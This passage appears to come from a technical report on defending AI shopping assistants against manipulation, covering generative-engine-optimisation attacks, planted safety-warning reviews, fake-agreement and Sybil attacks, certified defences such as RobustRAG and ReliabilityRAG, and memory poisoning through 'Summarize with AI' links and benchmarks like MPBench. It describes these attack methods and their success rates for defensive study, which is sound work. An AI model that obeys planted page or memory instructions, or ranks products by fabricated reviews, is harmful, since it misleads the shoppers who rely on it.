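A seller can also imitate the style of a credible source. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave six models a discussion in which one of four sources supported its estimate with impossible statistics, such as a margin of error far too narrow for the sample. These statistics increased the source's influence about 74% as much as valid ones did. The models could often spot the same errors when they reviewed the claim by itself.

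A checklist naming the exact errors also lowered trust in valid statistics. Claude Opus 4.5's reliance fell by 0.39 for the impossible figures and 0.18 for the valid ones, on a scale where 1 means the model fully adopts the source's estimate. Pradhan and Goley call this blanket scepticism, although Opus's reliance fell about twice as much for the impossible figures. *ConflictScore* (2026) reports a small trial in which having a model rate the trustworthiness of its documents before answering raised its score only from 85.03 to 85.19.

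Software can compute the weights better than the model can. It can use the shop's records of purchases, account dates and links between accounts, which the model can't see in a review, and confident prose doesn't affect its arithmetic. A reader model can extract the battery figure from each text, and the software can then combine the figures using the formula.

### SafeGEO

Generative engine optimisation (GEO) means rewriting web content so that AI systems mention it more often. In *SafeGEO*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a seller uses GEO to promote a product that doesn't suit the user. They wrote 600 requests, 100 in each of six categories, including baby monitors, office chairs and noise-cancelling headphones. ChatGPT's shopping research tool supplied the candidate products and source pages. GPT-5.5 then worked out each user's firm requirements and preferences,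 which the tested models did not see.

For each request, Wen and colleagues chose three products that were not the best answer. Each attack targeted one of them by rewriting a single page that its seller controlled. The 22 versions of the attack combined seven techniques, such as hiding a limitation, adding expert-sounding language or addressing the AI directly. In one version, which the paper calls authority laundering, a seller's page is disguised as an independent buyer's guide, which makes any weighting by apparent source type ineffective. A truthful page with the same layout served as the control.

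Wen and colleagues also tried five changes to the prompt or input. The table averages the eight attacks they considered most realistic.

| Share of trials with the target in the top three | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6-27B | Devstral Small 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful page | 3.4% | 8.1% | 12.7% |
| Attack, no defence | 79.6% | 78.3% | 90.9% |
| Require clear support for important claims | 64.5% | 67.3% | 88.2% |
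| Give reasons and citations | 64.6% | 85.8% | 93.2% |
| Check supporting and conflicting evidence before ranking | 49.9% | 39.1% | 73.2% |
| Compare claims across all sources | 68.1% | 73.8% | 87.8% |
| Ignore instructions in sources | 77.4% | 81.3% | 90.5% |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a larger model, put the target in its top three in 4.6% of trials with the truthful page and 72.6% under attack. Checking the evidence before ranking worked best on the three smaller models, but the target still reached the top three far more often than it did with the truthful page. On Qwen, the share of top recommendations that broke a firm requirement rose from 24.2% to 83.7% under attack, and the evidence check brought it down to 42.1%.

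Asking for citations did not reliably help, because a model can cite the seller's own page. On Gemma, the attacks that got the model to cite more misleading lines also promoted the target more. The target still entered the top three in 58.6% of the compared responses that recognised the product's flaw, compared with 92.8% of those that missed it.

All five defences left the weighing to the model. None limited the influence of the seller's page by a fixed amount, so the results don't show how well computed weights would work. The attacked page was also in every prompt, whereas a live system's retriever might not select it.

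### Planted safety warnings

Credibility weights matter for negative reviews as well as positive ones. In *Voluntary Servitude*, Zendel, Levy and colleagues (2026) planted reviews that warned of an invented hazard at established travel businesses and recommended a fictitious competitor, without giving the model any instructions. The tests covered ten services, such as surf schools and taxi drivers, with 50 requests each. The attacker wrote a quarter of the reviews on each page.

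The warnings led agents to recommend the fictitious business in 60.4% of cases, compared with 8.2% for accusations of unethical conduct in the same position, 6.8% for ordinary praise, and 0.7% with no planted text. The agents mostly ruled out the established businesses on safety grounds and chose what was left. The warnings' success rate ranged from 22.5% on Claude Haiku 4.5 to 86.5% on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Two deployed detectors of planted instructions let through 100% and 78% of the warnings.

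On a page of 120 reviews, the attack succeeded 74% of the time with only four planted reviews and 78% of the time with 32, although the test covered just one service and two models. A seller of earbuds could use the same method to claim that a rival's charging case had caught fire.

Zendel and colleagues defend the agent with an instruction in the system prompt. The agent must treat a safety claim as unverified if only a small minority of sources make it, or if the accounts making it resemble one another in wording, timing or structure. The agent may mention the claim but needs independent corroboration before ruling out a business.

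Across three models and three services, this instruction cut the attack's success rate from 68.4% to 3.6%. The agents still mentioned the hazard in 98.4% of answers, but ruled out a business because of it in only 4.0%, down from 90.9%. The instruction probably worked better than SafeGEO's because it blocked the one step the attack depended on. SafeGEO's sellers made many kinds of claims, so there was no single step to block.

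The attacker in this test did not know the rule. An attacker who knew it could post from unrelated accounts over several weeks and describe the hazard differently each time. Zendel and colleagues did not test that case.

The rule also delays genuine warnings. Suppose 1% of earbud models have a dangerous battery, and a review reporting a fire has a likelihood ratio of 2. The review raises the probability of danger to about 2%, which may be enough for a shopper to avoid the product, especially when nine others are available. But if the shop removed products on that basis, any seller could suspend a rival with one review. As a compromise, the shop could show the shopper the unverified warning and send it to a person for urgent review, while leaving the ranking unchanged.

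### Learning which sources are reliable

Some systems set weights by hand. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiplied each document's similarity to the query by a weight for its type, from 0.95 for peer-reviewed research to 0.30 for AI-generated text. In a test with 120 health documents, ten of them planted, this lowered the planted documents' share of the top five results only from 0.32 to 0.28. The share rose for two of the ten queries. Falsely labelled documents were harder to suppress. Such weights would help even less with T's reviews, since all 20 are the same type of source.

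RA-RAG learns weights from past accuracy. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, estimate them as follows:

1. Ask a set of test questions, and have the model answer each one separately from each source's documents.
2. Give every source a weight of 1.
3. For each question, accept the answer with the largest total weight behind it.
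4. Calculate each source's reliability r, the share of its answers that match the accepted ones. Questions it doesn't answer don't count.
5. Set its new weight to N·r − 1, where N is the number of sources, and repeat from step 3 until the weights settle.

In one of their examples, two of six sources gave the wrong date for a television series' return, one gave the right date, and three had no answer, so a simple majority vote would have picked the wrong date. The estimated reliabilities were 0.26 and 0.32 for the wrong sources and 0.89 for the right one. The wrong date therefore had a total weight of 1.48 (0.56 + 0.92), compared with 4.34 for the right date.

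Hwang and colleagues also tested nine sources, some correct 90% of the time and others only 10%. Majority voting became much less accurate once more than four sources were bad, while RA-RAG stayed fairly accurate. Consulting every source would be slow, so RA-RAG starts with the most reliable and stops once four have given a relevant answer. With 1,000 sources, this cut the model calls per question from 1,000 to about nine, and accuracy fell from 0.780 to 0.768.

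The method works less well when few other sources cover the same facts. For a social media account that posts breaking news, it estimated a reliability of 0.66, compared with 0.74 according to fact-checks. The same problem would arise with newly released earbuds, which few sources would have covered.

### Manufactured agreement and fake accounts

RA-RAG treats agreement as evidence of accuracy, so an attacker can try to fake agreement. Suppose eight websites review earbuds, and the seller of T secretly runs five that all publish the same false figures. In the first round every site has a weight of 1, so the false figures win five to three. The seller's sites then get a reliability of 1 and a weight of 7, while the honest sites get a reliability of 0 and a weight of −1, so every later round repeats the error. RA-RAG presumably withstood a majority of bad sources in the test because those sources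 didn't all give the same wrong answers.

The shop can break this loop by including questions whose answers it knows, such as battery times it has measured itself. But a patient seller could answer those truthfully, along with everything else that doesn't affect T. A site that answers nine questions out of ten correctly still has a reliability of 0.9 when it gives a false answer to the tenth. An attacker who buys or hacks a trusted account gets the same result faster, and Hwang and colleagues warn that their weights would not adjust until the next update.

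*Data Fusion* (2015) explains that copying is easier to detect from shared errors than from shared facts. Suppose two independent sites each get 20% of battery figures wrong, with errors spread evenly over ten values. Both will have the true figure for 64% of products, but the same wrong figure for only 0.4%. If two sites share several wrong figures, one probably copied the other, or both copied a third. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) notes that copying can also pass through a chain of sources, and that links between accounts can help reveal it. Honest sites that repeat T's official specifications should also count as one source for the battery figure, since none of them measured it.

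Language models have trouble recognising false corroboration on their own. Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, describe a television investigation that invented a fitness tracker, the Apollo-9, and published fake expert reviews, rankings and user comments about it. Several chatbots then recommended it. When the researchers tested ten agents themselves, the agents became worse at recognising planted evidence as the false claims appeared better corroborated. Prompting the agents to be cautious made them check more, but those that had already accepted a false claim rarely corrected themselves.

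Any symmetric reputation system is also vulnerable in theory to attacks in which one person creates many identities, according to Traupman's summary of Cheng and Friedman's *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (2005). A system is symmetric if its scores depend only on the pattern of ratings or links between accounts, so renaming the accounts changes nothing. An attacker can copy the entire honest network using fake accounts, including one in the position of the most respected user. Because the two networks have the same pattern, a symmetric formula has to give that fake account the same score as the user it copies.

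A system can avoid this result by measuring trust from particular accounts it already has reason to believe. One method treats trust as a flow through links of limited capacity. If the seller's fake accounts have three links to the trusted network, each with a capacity of 1, they can receive at most 3 units of trust in total, however many accounts the seller creates. SybilGuard, by Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues (2006), also relies on the fact that fake identities are easier to create than trusting relationships with real people.

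Shops usually have no such network of relationships. They can rely on verified purchases instead, which are a weaker signal but cost money to fake. If the shop keeps 15% of T's $50 price and the seller gets the rest back, each planted review costs the seller $7.50, and all four cost $30. A fee of $7.50 per review may deter a seller who wants thousands of reviews, but not one who needs only four.

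Christiano's *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* gives a more positive result for people who repeatedly choose things such as films or restaurants. It guarantees that any group of honest users will do nearly as well as if they had known the best items from the start, even when other groups have different tastes. The result applies less well to earbuds, which most people buy too rarely to learn much from their own choices.

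### The cost to new and small sellers

Signals that make fraud harder also count against honest newcomers. Suppose two equally good pairs of earbuds, one from an established brand and one from a new brand, each have five honest reviews that praise them. The established brand's reviewers have old accounts, so each review has a likelihood ratio of 2, and together the five raise even odds that the earbuds are good to 32 to 1, a probability of 97%. The new brand's reviewers have new accounts, so each review has a ratio of 1.4, and the probability is 84%. A system that ranks by these probabilities will place the new brand lower.

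Low weights can also perpetuate themselves. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon's system adjusted its weights after each query, but four of the eight source types never reached the top five and so kept their starting weights. A shop can counter this by reserving a few recommendations for new products, or by testing those products' main specifications itself.

A new seller's starting score involves a direct trade-off. One option is to begin at the average for new sellers and adjust as evidence arrives:

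reliability = (k + 3) / (n + 5)

where k is the number of claims that proved true out of n checked. A new seller starts at 0.60 and reaches 0.80 after five true claims. A seller caught in two false claims falls to 0.43, and would do better to open a new account and start again at 0.60. Lowering the starting score removes this incentive but penalises every honest newcomer. A deposit or identity check makes new accounts more expensive, but a $500 deposit is trivial for a large brand and a serious obstacle for someone who sells 20 pairs a month.

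Rules that favour institutions or require corroboration can also suppress accurate minority reports. Schuster and colleagues warn that individuals from marginalised groups can be more credible than institutions and still be drowned out. The only reviewer who says T hurts when worn with glasses may be the only one who wears them, so a lack of corroboration is weak evidence against the complaint. The system should pass it on to shoppers who wear glasses, even if it barely affects T's overall rank.

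## Cross-checking claims across many retrieved texts

Source weights depend on signals that a careful seller can fake. A system can also combine texts so that a few of them can't change the result. This works without identifying which of T's reviews the seller planted, as long as there aren't too many.

Averages are the simplest example. The seller's four 5-star reviews raise T's mean rating from 3.0 to 3.4 but leave the median at 3. Of the 16 honest reviewers, 12 gave 3 stars or fewer, so the two middle ratings of the 20 still come from that group. The seller would need eight planted reviews to move the median to 3.5 and nine to move it to 4.

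The median is a robust average, since planted ratings can't push it outside the range of the honest ones while they are in the minority. Another robust average, the trimmed mean, discards an equal share of ratings from each end. It works less well for T, because dropping the top four and bottom four of the 20 ratings removes every planted review but also the four honest 2-star reviews, which leaves a mean of 3.33. The median, however, can't distinguish between two products whose honest means are 2.8 and 3.3 if both have a median of 3.

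### Answering from each text separately

Written answers have no median. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, introduced a substitute for question answering called RobustRAG. As in the map-reduce pattern, the model reads each text separately, so a planted text can corrupt only its own answer. The system then combines the answers. One version works as follows:

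1. Split the k retrieved texts into groups of ω neighbours. The default is one text per group.
2. Ask the model the question once per group, and let it reply that it doesn't know.
3. Extract the keywords from each answer, counting a keyword at most once per answer.
4. Keep the keywords whose count is at least μ = min(α·n, β), where n is the number of groups that gave an answer, and α and β are settings.
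5. Give the model the question and the surviving keywords, without the texts, and have it write the final answer.

A review that repeats "40 hours" many times therefore adds only one to the count. But the threshold has to suit the number of planted texts. For short answers, Xiang and colleagues used α = 0.2 and β = 3, and mostly tested one planted text in ten. If all 20 of T's reviews gave an answer about the battery, the threshold would be 3, so the seller's four mentions of "40 hours" would reach the final prompt along with the true figure. Raising the threshold to 5 would remove them, but also anything that only three or four honest buyers had mentioned.

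Keywords lose too much information when the answer is a paragraph, so a second version combines predictions from the texts as the model writes. For each new token, the model computes probabilities from each text alone, and the system adds up each candidate token's probabilities. If the leading token's total exceeds the runner-up's by more than a margin η, the system writes that token. Otherwise, it writes the token the model would have chosen without any texts. A probability can't exceed 1, so no text can add more than 1 to a token's total.

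### The certificate

RobustRAG is a certified defence, which means that for some questions there is a proof that no set of k' planted texts can make the answer wrong. The proof holds even if the attacker knows the algorithm, the model and the question, and can write anything in those texts.

The reasoning is easiest to follow for multiple-choice questions, where the answer with the most votes wins. Let g be the winner's lead over the runner-up among the texts that the attacker can't touch. Each planted text adds at most one vote to the runner-up, so the winner can't change if

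g > k'

Suppose all 16 honest reviews of T mention its battery life, with 12 calling it short and four calling it long, so g = 8. Seven false reviews calling it long would narrow the count to 12 to 11, eight would tie it, and nine would reverse the majority. The seller's existing four reviews only bring the count to 12 to 8.

This assumes that the planted reviews are added to the honest ones. If the assistant reads a fixed number of reviews, each planted one also displaces an honest one. Xiang and colleagues allow for this by counting only the texts certain to remain. Suppose the assistant reads 16 reviews, and the planted ones displace those from buyers who reported short battery life. Three planted reviews then leave 9 votes to 7 for short battery life, and four produce a tie. The seller of T already has four, so an operator who can have the assistant read every review should do so.

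A live shop also doesn't know which votes are planted. If it sees 12 votes to 8 for "short", it can conclude that most honest reviewers say "short" only if at most three of the 20 reviews are planted, since removing three votes from the winner leaves 9 to 8. The shop should base the number of planted reviews it assumes on what false reviews cost. At the earlier figure of $7.50 each, a seller would pay $67.50 for the nine that would reverse the vote.

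The keyword version needs a longer check. Keywords that already reach the threshold in the answers from clean texts will always be kept, and those more than k' short of it never will. The attacker can control which of the remaining keywords are kept. The check tries every combination of these, has the model write an answer for each, and keeps the worst score. Because it needs the correct answer and a clean set of texts, it can be used to evaluate a system in advance but not to guarantee an individual recommendation.

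Xiang and colleagues ran these checks with Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, two small open models, for one planted text in ten.

| Task | Score with no attack | Certified score |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions about the news | 78–81% | 69–71% |
| Short answers about the news | 61–71% | 31–38% |
| Short answers to general search questions | 53–62% | 26–36% |
| Biographies, graded from 0 to 100 | 62–71 | 39–51 |

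The certified score is a lower bound on accuracy that holds whatever the planted text says, so real attacks usually do less damage than the bound allows. On short-answer questions about the news, the keyword version with Mistral had a certified score of 38%, but it answered 72% of questions correctly when the researchers planted an instruction, compared with 5% for the undefended system. The certified score falls as the number of planted texts grows, and reaches zero when five of the ten retrieved texts are planted.

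Multiple-choice questions did about twice as well as short answers because the system can count identical votes. This favours the restricted fields described earlier, since software can take a vote or a median of their values without deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing.

Larger groups of texts let the model read more at once but leave fewer votes. In one case, reading texts one at a time lowered accuracy by 7 percentage points when there was no attack. Groups of three removed that loss but lowered the certified score. RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as an undefended system.

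### A graph of contradictions

Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, object that RobustRAG throws away too much of what the texts contain. Their method uses the separate answers only to decide which documents to trust, and then gives the model those documents in full:

1. Have the model answer the question from each document alone, and drop documents that don't help.
2. Have a second model, trained to recognise contradictions, compare every pair of answers.
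3. Draw a graph with one point per document and a line between any two whose answers contradict each other.
4. Find the largest set of documents with no lines between them.
5. If several sets are equally large, choose the one with the higher-ranked documents.
6. Answer the question from that set.

In one example, documents 1, 2 and 3 form a consistent set, and so do documents 1, 2 and 5. The system picks the first set because document 3 ranks above document 5. Twenty documents have about a million possible sets, which a computer can check in milliseconds.

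If the contradiction checker never errs, the method selects exactly the honest documents whenever they outnumber the planted ones. Honest documents then all agree with one another and contradict every planted one, so any consistent set that includes a planted document contains only planted documents and is smaller than the honest set.

For an imperfect checker, the guarantee covers at most one planted document in five. Let m be the number of honest documents, ε₁ the chance that the checker sees a contradiction between two honest answers, and ε₂ the chance that it misses one between an honest and a planted answer. The conditions are

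ε₁ < μ/m and ε₂ < ((1 − μ)m − 1) / ((1 + δ)·e·m)

where e is about 2.718, μ is a constant below 1/2 and δ one between 0 and 1. Under these conditions, the chance that a planted document gets into the chosen set shrinks exponentially as the number of documents grows.

The first condition is demanding. With 20 documents, four of them planted, and μ = 1/4, the checker must report false contradictions for fewer than 1.6% of honest pairs, though it can miss up to about 25% of real contradictions. The checker that Shen and colleagues used is right about 91% of the time on a standard test of ordinary sentences and 70% on a deliberately hard one. Those figures cover all its verdicts, not just false contradictions, but they make it doubtful that the condition holds. The proof also treats errors as independent, whereas a wording that causes one error will probably cause others. Simulations were more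 encouraging. When the checker reported false contradictions for 5% of honest pairs and missed 20% or 40% of real ones, planted documents rarely got through until they made up more than about three of 10 documents or seven of 20.

In tests on GPT-4o-mini with ten documents, ReliabilityRAG answered 76% of news questions correctly without an attack and 70% when an attacker planted an instruction in the top document. The undefended system scored 77% and 49%, respectively. On biographies without an attack, ReliabilityRAG scored 80 out of 100 and RobustRAG scored 61, so keeping whole documents preserved more information.

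For longer lists, the system draws small samples of documents, favouring those with more weight, and builds the graph from the samples' answers. With 50 documents, a planted one entered the final selection for 61% of questions when it ranked first and for 0.8% when it ranked last. Favouring high-ranked documents is sensible in web search, where search engines have fought manipulation for decades. A shop's ranking measures relevance more than reliability, and Yin and colleagues showed that a seller can improve it by repeating shoppers' search terms. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that relying on search rank may not work in other settings. Instead, a shop could order the texts by the source weights discussed earlier.

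They also tried an attack that presents the true and false answers as alternatives, which the checker seldom treats as a contradiction. The planted document at rank one then passed the check for 72% of questions, but accuracy didn't fall, because the model usually chose the answer that the other documents supported. For T, an equivalent review would give the battery life as "20 to 40 hours". It contradicts neither figure and might still help T in a search for long-lasting earbuds.

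### Newer methods for question answering

Two methods from 2026 avoid asking the model for a separate answer from each text. Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *RAGSentinel*, instead measure how each document changes the internal state of a separate, smaller model when it is added to the question. They subtract what the documents have in common and find the geometric median of what is left, which is the point c that minimises

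Σ ‖c − z_i‖

where z_i is document i's remaining effect. This extends the ordinary median to many dimensions and is similarly hard for a minority to move. The system drops documents that lie far from it.

With Mistral-7B and one planted document in ten, the defense held the attack success rate on general search questions to 4%, compared with 40% for the undefended system and 11% for RobustRAG. It took about a third of RobustRAG's time. Protection weakened as the number of planted documents increased, and with four or more in ten, the system gave the attacker's chosen wrong answers more often than correct ones. The defense's certificate requires most documents to be honest and a clear gap between the effects of honest and planted documents. Nothing ensures that gap, and Quan and colleagues state that some false documents may not show it. An example could be a review that differs from honest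 ones only in saying 40 hours instead of 20.

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) retrieves a few more texts than it needs and forms every subset of a fixed size. It represents each subset by its texts' embeddings, chooses the subset closest to the majority of the others, and passes an average of that subset's embeddings to the model. This works only if most subsets contain no planted text. With eight texts and subsets of three, one planted text leaves 35 of the 56 subsets clean, but two leave only 20, so the certificate covers only one planted text.

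The certificate limits how far the combined meaning can shift, which is weaker than guaranteeing a correct answer. In one typical setting, the average limit was 1.23 radians, or about 70 degrees, where 90 degrees means two embeddings have nothing in common. In practice, the method resisted attacks much better than this limit guarantees. With Mistral-7B, attacks succeeded 1% of the time on general search questions and 3% on questions that combine several facts, compared with 9% and 24% for RobustRAG. However, accuracy on the questions that combine several facts was lower, at 37% compared with 56%.

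### No equivalent for rankings of item text

All of these methods are for question answering, and no one appears to have published a comparable certificate for a recommender that ranks items by their text. Yang and colleagues note that most defences still target conventional recommenders. The text defences in the 2026 survey *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* are detectors, including P-Scanner, a language model fine-tuned on poisoned product titles.

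*PORE* (2023) is the closest certified result for recommendations, and it covers ratings. It builds many recommenders, each from a random sample of the ratings table, and combines their lists. It guarantees that a certain fraction of the top N items stays the same whatever ratings a limited number of fake users submit. That would help against the seller's 5-star ratings but not against T's description or web page.

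### Items with too few independent witnesses

Question-answering tests usually supply several texts that address the same fact, whereas a product description often has one author. In *SCI-Defense*, the attacker can rewrite only its own listing, but this limit doesn't hinder the attack when that listing is the only source. If only T's description names its codec, then only that description counts in a vote on the codec. The other nine descriptions can't correct it because they describe other earbuds.

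Cross-checking the recommendation itself works no better. If the model read each of the ten descriptions alone and named the best earbuds, it would probably name ten different products, and each answer would contradict all the others. The largest consistent set would then contain only one document. ReliabilityRAG would choose the highest-ranked one, so the assistant would recommend whatever the retriever had put first. Shen and colleagues concede that when a question has several valid answers, their method favours the view of the top documents. The vote therefore has to be on one fact about one item at a time.

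New items rarely have enough reviews to outvote planted ones. If three-quarters of the honest reviewers who mention the battery say its life is short, their lead over the rest is half the number who mention it. T would therefore need more than eight honest reviews on the subject to withstand four planted ones. If only one honest review in five mentions the battery, T would need more than 40 honest reviews in total. With three honest reports of 20 hours, as in the earlier example, the seller's four reviews win the vote.

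Honest buyers who copy the false battery figure from the box are a further problem, because the certificates count texts rather than independent measurements. These buyers' texts add to the false total but don't count toward the k' planted texts that the proof allows for.

Honest reviewers can disagree without either side being wrong. If ten buyers like T's heavy bass and six dislike it, a vote removes the opinion that would matter most to a shopper who prefers a lighter sound. The system could keep both opinions and use the one from buyers like the shopper, but the more closely it tailors its evidence to the shopper, the fewer planted texts a seller needs to change the result. Suppose four of T's 16 honest reviewers are runners, and three say the earbuds fall out while one says they stay in. Two planted reviews from supposed runners would produce a tie, and three would reverse the result.

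### What reading items separately loses

Recommending also requires comparing items, which isolation prevents. Zhang, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Ranked by Position*, measured the resulting loss in ranking quality with 25 candidate films per user. A small Llama model that scored all the candidates in one prompt reached an NDCG@10 of 0.829, compared with 0.763 when a model scored each film separately.

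Their study also gives a reason to accept some of that loss. In the joint prompt, an attacker who could try 50 orders of the same candidates moved 12% of irrelevant films into the top five without changing their text. On books, the figure reached 57% for one model. Separate scoring eliminated the effect. For films, a model built to ignore the order of the candidates also eliminated it, while still comparing them, and scored 0.784. Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker submits the list. An ordinary seller can't do that, but one who tunes a description for the retriever may influence where it appears.

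A recommender could get some of both benefits by working in two stages. It would first read the reviews of each product separately and settle each fact by vote or median, then compare the products using only the settled facts. A missing codec or a shorter battery life would still count against T. The recommender would lose comparisons made inside a review, such as a buyer's remark that T sounds better than last year's model, unless the developer adds a field for them. RobustRAG has a similar limitation with questions that need facts from several texts.

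If software makes the comparison and every fact it uses has a certificate, the ranking is certified too. This condition is hard to meet in a real catalogue. Comparing ten earbuds on five facts each takes 50 facts. If each fact independently has a 95% chance of enough agreement for a certificate, the chance that all 50 are certified is only about 8%. Many facts won't affect which product comes first, so an operator could concentrate on those that would change the top three.

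### Facts that outside records can settle

For some facts, the shop can avoid the vote by consulting a record that reviewers and merchants can't edit.

| Fact | Record to check | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Price and delivery cost | The shop's checkout | The seller changes the real price after the recommendation |
| Stock and delivery time | Warehouse and courier data | The seller ships its own goods and reports the dates itself |
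| Codec and water resistance | A test report or certification register | The report covers an earlier version of the product |
| Battery life | The shop's own measurement | Each test costs money, and the seller may supply an unusually good sample |
| How often buyers return it | The shop's returns data | New items have no history, and buyers may keep a poor product that is cheap |
| Comfort, sound, appearance, value for money | None | Only buyers can report these, and they differ honestly |

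A specification sheet from T's manufacturer is not an outside record if the manufacturer is also the seller. Checking a retailer's listing against the sheet can reveal a copying error, but it can't reveal a false figure that the manufacturer supplied, because accurate copies will repeat it. For battery life, one measurement by the shop is better evidence than any number of reviews, because adding planted reviews can't change the measurement.

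Returns data are useful for qualities that no instrument measures. The return rate includes every buyer, even the many who never write a review, so a few false purchases have little effect. If 60 of 500 buyers sent T back, the rate is 12%, and four purchases that the seller makes and keeps lower it only to 11.9%. A high return rate doesn't show why buyers sent the earbuds back, but if reviewers call them comfortable, it is a good reason to have a person read those reviews.

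## Controlling what enters memory and recording where it came from

Votes and medians work when the assistant retrieves several texts about T at once. But it can also retrieve a memory entry months after saving it, when no other retrieved text contradicts it. The assistant may also treat the entry as a fact about its user and give it more weight than a stranger's web page. An operator can limit the damage by restricting what the assistant saves and by recording where each entry came from.

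### "Summarize with AI" links

Companies already try to plant entries in assistants' memories. In February 2026, Microsoft described links behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on websites and in emails. Clicking one opens the user's assistant with a prefilled prompt to summarize the page and also to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first.

Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health and legal services. All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. The most aggressive prompts were written to store whole passages of advertising. Anyone can add such a button with free software.

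Microsoft established that companies were trying this, but did not report how many clicks changed a real user's memory or whether later recommendations shifted. Its demonstration with a fictional website ended with the site listed among the assistant's saved memories. Results varied between assistants and over time, and several previously reported attacks on Copilot, Microsoft's own assistant, no longer worked. The researchers counted prompts in links sent by email, so they would have missed buttons that appeared only on websites.

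Microsoft advises users to check where a link leads before clicking, review their saved memories, delete any they don't recognise, and consider clearing the memory after clicking a suspicious link. Security teams can search email, chat and click records for links to AI assistants that carry prompts containing words such as "remember" or "trusted source". Copilot filters known attack patterns, separates the user's instructions from outside content, and lets users see and edit what it has stored.

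Some of this advice is easy to get around. A keyword search misses a reworded prompt. Microsoft also suggests asking the assistant to justify a suspicious recommendation, but in Paeng's trials, how a model said it would treat a product did not match how it ranked that product. Separating instructions from outside content also misses pre-filled prompts, because they arrive as the user's own message, so the software has to record that a link supplied the words.

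### How outside text reaches memory

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* identifies four write channels, or ways in which an agent comes to save something:

- An explicit instruction makes the agent save a statement as given.
- A standing policy in the system prompt tells the agent to save whatever seems relevant.
- Compaction summarises the conversation when it gets too long or the session ends.
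- Learning from experience turns a completed task into a stored procedure.

Only the first channel needs a command. In the other three, the model selects what to keep, so it can store a plain claim because the claim looks useful.

MPBench, a benchmark from the same study, contains 3,240 attacks in six classes. In each attack, an agent works on a task that includes planted text. A language model then checks whether the attacker's message is in memory, and a later session tests whether a saved message changes the agent's behaviour. The study compared two general-purpose agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both running on the open model GPT-OSS-120B. In the table, "used" means the share of saved messages that affected the later session.

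| Attack class | What the planted text does | OpenClaw: saved | OpenClaw: used | HERMES: saved | HERMES: used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | Orders the agent to save something | 18% | 44% | 43% | 86% |
| Conditional command | Makes the order depend on an ordinary reply from the user, such as "yes" | 68% | 14% | 76% | 93% |
| Repetition | Repeats a claim so that compaction keeps it | 45% | 11% | 85% | 70% |
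| Policy-conformant fact | Presents a false claim as useful information | 8% | 6% | 65% | 42% |
| False precedent | Describes a past success that never happened | 32% | 12% | 73% | 35% |
| Poisoned procedure | Adds a step to a task that the agent will store as a skill | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58% | 62% |

Multiplying the two rates for each class and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5% on OpenClaw and 43% on HERMES. HERMES has a looser policy on what to save, and it compacts its memory at only 2,200 characters. It also copies its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw reads its memory only when the agent decides to search it.

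Eager saving and automatic loading also make an assistant more useful. A shopper who once mentioned having small ears gets suitable earbud recommendations a year later without mentioning it again, and the assistant doesn't have to decide to search its memory. The same two features also preserve a claim from T's web page. MPBench measured only the risk, so the benefit is an inference. The two agents also differ in several ways, so we can't tell from the results how much of the gap comes from saving more and how much from loading everything.

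T's page only has to include a false battery figure that looks worth remembering; it doesn't need to include a command. If 1,000 shoppers' assistants opened the page and behaved as these agents did with policy-conformant facts, about five would later act on the claim if they were all OpenClaw assistants, compared with about 270 if they were all HERMES assistants.

How often planted text enters memory also depends on the memory software. *MemoryDojo* planted one passage in a tool result and found it in memory in 98–99% of runs on four of five systems. The fifth, Mem0, extracts facts from a session and kept the passage in 61% of runs, which rose to 77% when the text was refined against it. The planted content also spread into later entries, even though the benchmark left retrieved memories out of each new session's record. An agent that had acted on the planted text recorded its own action,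 which could then pass for an established precedent. Rules for writing to memory therefore have to cover the agent's notes about its own actions as well as about what it read.

### Screening entries before saving them

*When Agents Remember Too Much* tested a screen called AM-Sentry on assistants that handle email and calendars. Without a defence, the assistants saved about 98% of the planted messages, and about 60% of attacks later changed what the assistant did. AM-Sentry offers three policies for deciding what to save. In the loosest, a language model simply judges whether an entry will be useful. In the middle one, the model gives four scores between 0 and 1, and software combines them:

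U = 0.6 · utility + 0.4 · reliability

V = type · (1 − origin)

The software saves the entry if its usefulness U is above 0.4 and its vulnerability V is below 0.6. The type score is 1 for an instruction, 0.5 for a preference and 0 for a fact. The origin score is 1 for the user and 0.2 for an untrusted outside message.

Suppose T's web page gets an origin score of 0.2. An instruction to recommend T has a V of 0.8, so the software rejects it. A note that the user prefers T has a V of 0.4 and passes that test. The claim that T runs for 40 hours counts as a fact, so its V is 0 regardless of its source. Even if the model rates the claim as essential but completely unreliable, U is 0.6 and the software saves the claim. The policy therefore blocks instructions but lets through the text that would help T's seller most.

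Under the strictest policy, a model applies a seven-point checklist and rejects any entry that seems likely to change the agent's behaviour. A second model looks for signs that the first was manipulated. This policy let in an average of 15% of planted messages with GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini-2.5-Flash, but 77% with the small Llama 3.1 8B. Adding a check at memory retrieval kept overall attack success below 12% on the three stronger models and at 20% on Llama.

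The defence reduced usefulness only slightly on most models. The test used 32 emails and calendar events from an invented working week, followed by questions and tasks. On A-Mem, one of the five memory systems, the strictest policy or the retrieval check lowered the match between the assistant's answers and the reference answers by 0.01–0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Llama also blocked many legitimate entries. ExpeL, which stores past action plans instead of facts, lost more usefulness as the policy became stricter. The developers chose the weights by intuition, and the attackers in the test did not know about the defence.

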